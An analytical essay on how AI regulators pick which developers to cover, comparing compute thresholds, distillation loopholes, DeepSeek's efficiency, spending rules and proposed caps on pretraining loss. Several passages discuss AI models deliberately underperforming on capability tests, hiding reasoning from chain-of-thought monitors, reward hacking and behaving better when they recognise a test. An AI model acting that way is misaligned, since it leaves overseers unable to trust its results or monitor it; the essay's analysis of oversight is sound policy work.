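In November 2026, California published recommendations that depend less on a compute threshold. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The agency also wants power to order emergency shutdowns and to limit AI that designs its own successors.

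### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two figures.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October, he warned that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

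On 30 November, David Sacks argued that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he worries that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small companies and independent developers.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the first part of this argument. If training some frontier models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below them. But the concern about cost remains. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

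Whether the rule would burden start-ups therefore depends mostly on how it defines a large developer. Under a revenue test like California's, a start-up with $20 million in sales would avoid the heaviest duties even if its model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But a fixed revenue test will include more companies as the industry grows, so Sacks's word "eventually" still matters.

Sacks also disagrees with Anthropic about the kind of regulation AI needs. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of an approval system. Sacks has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that many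 industries do well under safety rules and that licensing doesn't necessarily give established companies control of their regulator.

### How fast a threshold loses its effect

Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly 10²⁶ FLOP when a law with that threshold comes into force. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches 10²⁵ after

years = ln 10 / ln g

This table uses three rates from earlier sections: Patel and Han's measurement on small models, a common older estimate, and Anson Ho's guess, which includes post-training.

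| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Years until it reaches 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1.0 |

At every rate of progress, a developer could reach the capability without crossing the threshold almost as soon as the law took effect. The faster the progress, the further below the threshold a model with the capability could be, and the more developers could build one. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations makes up for about five years of progress at the slowest rate, but only one year at the fastest.

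California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. At the fastest rate, the threshold could become ten times too high between reviews. The department can only recommend a new figure, which the legislature then has to pass. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission can act faster because it can change the figure itself.

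A method that cuts compute by a larger factor at larger scales weakens high thresholds more than low ones. Suppose it cuts the compute needed threefold for a capability that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP, and twelvefold for one that used to take 10²⁶. The first now takes 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the second takes 8.3 × 10²⁴, which is below even Anthropic's proposed threshold.

They also make past rates of progress a poor guide to the future. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who only scales up the same transformer. Measured progress is rapid, but the compute needed for any particular capability doesn't fall. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, thresholds will last longer than the headline rates suggest.

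### Capability that training compute doesn't count

Distillation lets a developer get the benefit of a large training run without repeating it. For language models, the developer usually fine-tunes one model (the student) on answers generated by the model from the large run (the teacher). Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most generated with R1.

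If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher model's answers using less than one ten-thousandth of the compute in the EU threshold, not counting the smaller amount needed to write the answers. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it scored 47.0%. This controlled comparison shows that much of the gain came from the teacher's answers, not just from additional training.

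Under the EU rule, the developer counts the compute that generated the answers but not the much larger run that trained the teacher, which counts toward a different model. The base model's pretraining took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the distilled model stays below 10²⁵. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. But the run described above would have cost a few thousand dollars at most, so a clause based on the cost of distillation can miss very effective distillation.

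Compute used after training can also improve performance, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts like those in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Neither adds to a model's training compute.

Repeated attempts are most useful when the user can check the results, and some dangerous tasks are easy to check. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. On such tasks, a model well below the threshold could match a larger model's success rate if the user can run enough attempts. The compute needed for inference, which is running a finished model, limits who can do this, but legal thresholds based on training compute don't include it.

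### DeepSeek and export controls

What made a model capable also matters for export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2024, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, an open model that it reported was comparable to GPT-4o. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

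DeepSeek reported training V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, weaker versions of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate excludes earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many news reports treated it as the cost of the whole project. When R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, became widely known the following month, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

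People drew very different conclusions about export controls, depending on what they thought explained the result.

| Main explanation for DeepSeek's result | Implication for export controls |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek found unusually efficient methods | Limiting chips does less than expected, and may encourage efficiency |
| Methods had improved at their normal pace | Chips still matter, because any company with better methods and more chips will be further ahead |
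| DeepSeek distilled American models | Governments and companies also need to restrict access to model outputs |
| DeepSeek had more or better chips than it disclosed | Governments need to enforce the controls better |

DeepSeek did use efficient methods for V3. The model is a mixture-of-experts network with a compressed memory of earlier text, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which makes training faster. But DeepSeek didn't publish a full-size comparison with an ordinary recipe, so outsiders can't measure the combined compute-equivalent gain from these methods.

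Amodei favoured the second explanation in a January 2025 essay. He argued that V3 was close to the existing trend of falling costs and roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older. On this view, export controls hadn't failed, because a company with the same methods and many more chips would build a better model. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, but it is sensible to compare a model with the trend before crediting a breakthrough.

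OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* later that year, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that web pages in V3's pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly.

Distillation is a more plausible explanation for part of V3's ability than for the jump in reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, which made it hard to copy, and R1-Zero made its large gain on the AIME through reinforcement learning on its own answers. Distilled text in the base model could still have made that training more effective. To test this, someone would have to pretrain V3 again without text from other companies' models, but DeepSeek hasn't released its training data.

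The number of chips matters more for explaining the research that preceded V3 than for explaining its final run, since the reported hours are plausible for a model of its size. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from the family that includes the H100 and H800. If that is right, the low cost of the final run depended on a large and expensive research programme, and restricting chips could slow the next programme even if each training run became cheap.

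### Other ways to choose which developers to regulate

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before SB 53, considers thresholds based on the developer and on the model's cost, capabilities and effects on society. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treats which companies to cover as an open question.

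Capability tests are a more direct measure of what regulators care about than training compute is. A distilled model trained with little compute would fall under the law if a test showed that it had, say, dangerous biological knowledge. But testing has to wait until the model is trained, and by then the developer's staff may already be using it. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, which tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. A model might even do badly on purpose. A law that relied only on tests would also have to specify which of the many new models need testing, a choice Heim and Koessler would base on training compute.

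Rules based on a developer's size or spending do not require counting training operations. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. DeepSeek's reported spending of $5.6 million on V3 would just meet the second condition. Whether the company met the first would depend on how much of its research and hardware spending counted.

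A spending rule can cover compute for experiments and inference, if the law counts them. That makes it better suited to the risk that a company will use AI to speed up its own research, since that risk depends on everything the company runs. It also doesn't weaken when one training run becomes more efficient. Its main gap is that it can miss a small team that obtains a dangerous capability cheaply.

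California's law requires the Department of Technology, when choosing between definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

| Basis for the rule | Can developers know before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from chip and cloud records | Efficient or distilled models |
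| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Depends on the test and the effort put into it |
| Revenue or spending | Usually | Yes, through an audit | Small developers with capable models |

Some proposals combine several of these measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists signs of a developer's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in yearly spending on AI research, and training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. It has a separate requirement that the developer's systems have frontier capabilities. A regulator could instead examine a developer more closely if it met any one measure, so that large companies couldn't avoid scrutiny by training efficiently and small ones couldn't avoid it by having little revenue. That would miss fewer dangerous models, but more developers would have to prove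 that theirs are safe.

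## Proposals to limit pretraining loss

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get more ability from each training run. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limiting the result of pretraining instead. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

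*OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) links the timing to two alarming pieces of news. METR had estimated that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Days later, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Suppose the next limit is a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, and companies may go below it once their monitoring software catches 99% of the rule-breaking that testers plant in trial runs. Before a big pretraining run, OpenAI could train small models with the same recipe and extrapolate their losses. If the big run would end below 0.70 and the monitors catch only 90%, OpenAI would have to stop the run early or wait until the monitors catch 99%. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. At the 2026 rate of decline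 that Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI would go from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

### Why limit loss rather than compute

A more efficient training recipe lets a developer match an older model while staying below a compute threshold. Both models would have the same loss, so a loss limit would still apply. The limit would also cover gains from better data, as long as those data help the model predict the test text.

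Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, agrees with this part of the argument. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed so much that training compute is a far worse guide to ability than loss. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

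Loss also summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki argues that a fall in loss can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. But developers can't infer from it which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Companies would therefore have to choose the limits without knowing which abilities might appear just beyond them. Hooker makes the same complaint about compute thresholds.

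An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), gives a more specific reason to limit pretraining. Pachocki explains that OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning. A limit on pretraining loss might therefore restrain the abilities that are hardest to monitor. Gains that depend on written reasoning would remain, but monitors could at least read that reasoning.

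### A common limit needs a common test

The published losses can't support a shared limit yet. Both companies measure loss on their own code, and the results are on very different scales:

| Model | Loss on its developer's own test text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two models score close to each other on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. That comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. A limit of 0.70 would stop OpenAI's next model but have no effect on Anthropic, whose first Claude model already had a loss of 0.313.

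An outside evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text and report the loss per byte. Each company could instead set limits using its own measure of loss, but its competitors would have to trust that those limits were as strict as their own.

### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence includes natural experiments, which are comparisons in which one factor stays the same without a researcher holding it fixed.

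Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Better pretraining, as measured by loss, can't explain that 10.5-point rise. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of it, because developers can also change the fine-tuning examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the first of the three that could reason at length before answering, so its score may partly reflect using more compute per question. Equal loss doesn't prove that the models share a base model, since two different networks can predict the same files equally well.

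The scores of OpenAI's models, rearranged, allow a comparison in two directions:

| Pretraining loss | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5; o3: 149 |
| 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No matching model |

In the first column, lower loss is associated with a gain of 10 points. In the first row, reasoning training is associated with a gain of 15.5 to 22 points at almost the same loss. Neither comparison isolates one cause, because GPT-4.5 was also larger than GPT-4o, and o3 came out later than o1 and was trained with much more reinforcement learning.

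A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3, which is a serious problem if the limit is meant to track current ability. But the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.5's better pretraining mattered less, because only o3 had reasoning training. Testing a model like o3 built on GPT-4.5 would show whether the same training adds more to a stronger base model. If the effects of pretraining and reasoning training simply added up, that model would score about 159. A higher score would mean that a loss limit also holds back some of the gains from reinforcement learning.

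GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz, but GPT-5.5 came out much later and benefited from many other changes. On the published figures, GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's, so a limit set at that level in 2023 would barely have affected most of the models OpenAI released over the next three years.

### How much progress would remain under a cap

These examples show that models can improve at a fixed loss, but they were chosen to make that point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimates the usual rate. Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, collected 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model and fitted this equation:

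ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Log-perplexity is the loss, adjusted here to make models with different tokenizers comparable. The coefficient b describes how the index changes with loss among models released at the same time. The coefficient c describes how much the index rises per year among models with the same loss, so c is the one that matters for a cap on loss.

The estimate for c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

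Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The cap would remove the gains that come with lower loss and leave the other 52%, so two years of normal progress would take nearly four. Halving is the upper limit if companies respond by moving researchers and compute into post-training, because the remaining gains would then arrive at least as fast as before. Ivanov adds that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

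The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code or a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training cutoffs. This somewhat eases the worry that OpenAI's curve depends on using code as the test text, but it can't rule it out, because the sample included none of OpenAI's closed models.

The equation explains 90% of the variance in scores, but that doesn't show that c would stay the same under a cap. The coefficient covers everything that improved with time and didn't lower the loss. Some of that improvement may come from distillation from stronger closed models. If a cap covered the leading companies too, those models would improve more slowly, and the models distilled from them might as well. Some may also come from training towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page mentions evidence that developers of open-weight models do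 this more aggressively than others.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of how good a base model is. If newer base models are better in ways that perplexity on the test text doesn't measure, the regression attributes their advantage to release date. A cap on perplexity wouldn't restrict those improvements, but a broader limit on pretraining might.

Other errors could make the 52% estimate too low. Every model in the sample is a reasoning model, so the estimate excludes gains from the original switch to reasoning. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points on Anthropic's index in about eight months at constant loss. That is roughly 16 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's rate. Another invention as important as reasoning would make a cap on pretraining loss much less effective for as long as the invention's benefits lasted.

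Ivanov also doubts that the result would carry over to closed models once post-training and extra compute when answering were the only ways left to improve. Companies would then have a much stronger incentive to develop those methods. But they might exhaust the gains reinforcement learning can get from a given base model. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models had higher ceilings in reinforcement learning, so a cap that kept base models small could slow progress by more than half, which would make "at most" wrong.

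### What developers would do about a limit

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

A milder trick would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose one punctuation mark makes up 1% of the tokens in the test, and a developer makes the base model give it a probability of only 1 in 20,000. The loss at those positions is ln 20,000, or 9.9, which raises the average by about 0.1. OpenAI's total improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra was about 0.14. The developer could then fix the fault with little compute during post-training.

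An auditor would probably spot a missing punctuation mark, but some ways of making the loss look worse resemble ordinary engineering choices. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. A model tested while its learning rate is still high has a worse loss than the finished model would, a problem that also affects comparisons of optimizers. Developers could also add other training objectives, or switch to text diffusion, which generates text by refining many words together and doesn't train on ordinary next-token loss. They might also leave the test in a different format from the training data.

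A company under a limit on pretraining loss could let its models' loss rise without intending to cheat, and it would lose little by doing so because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look weak on a capability index would hurt the company more, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would have a better chance of discovering the lie.

The third drawback is that a cap would encourage companies to take smaller, cheaper base models and give them much more reinforcement learning. They might even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit doesn't apply. Kaplan thinks this could make AI more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers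 didn't want.

Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four models post-trained at around the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger models behaved better, but Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to normal use. The audit doesn't test the situation Kaplan fears, which would require comparing a small base model given a lot of reinforcement learning with a larger one given less, at equal final ability.

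OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can complete more tasks without a written chain of thought, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. But Kaplan argues that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and considers it riskier to restrict pretraining alone. Before agreeing on a limit, both companies could test whether monitors improve faster than the models they monitor.

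### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding measures that cover the rest of development. These include a capability index such as ECI, measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement.

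Kaplan also mentions a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a cooling-off period after a company trains a new frontier model. The company would wait some days before using the model for capabilities research, giving evaluators time to test it. Amodei had announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A company can continue reinforcement learning on existing models during such a delay, which creates a mild version of the incentive Kaplan warns about.

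Using several measures closes some of the gaps in a loss limit but creates other problems. A capability index can be calculated only after the model is trained, and its benchmarks can saturate. How much AI speeds up research is also hard to measure. Kahn reports that even for the overall pace of research at Anthropic, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. The companies would also have to agree on what happens when the measures conflict, for example when a model's loss is below the limit but its capability score is unremarkable. If a company could choose which measure to follow, adding measures would weaken the rule.

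The two proposals rest on different views of where capability comes from. Pachocki describes most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. If so, developers should eventually run out of gains from a given base model, and a cap on loss would slow them more each year. Kaplan assumes that reinforcement learning can keep adding enough capability to need its own limits. OpenAI gained another 6.5 AECI points between o1 and o3 with almost no change in loss, which favours Kaplan's view over that period. To find out whether such gains eventually run out, a company would have to keep training one base model with more and more reinforcement learning and publish its scores along the way.
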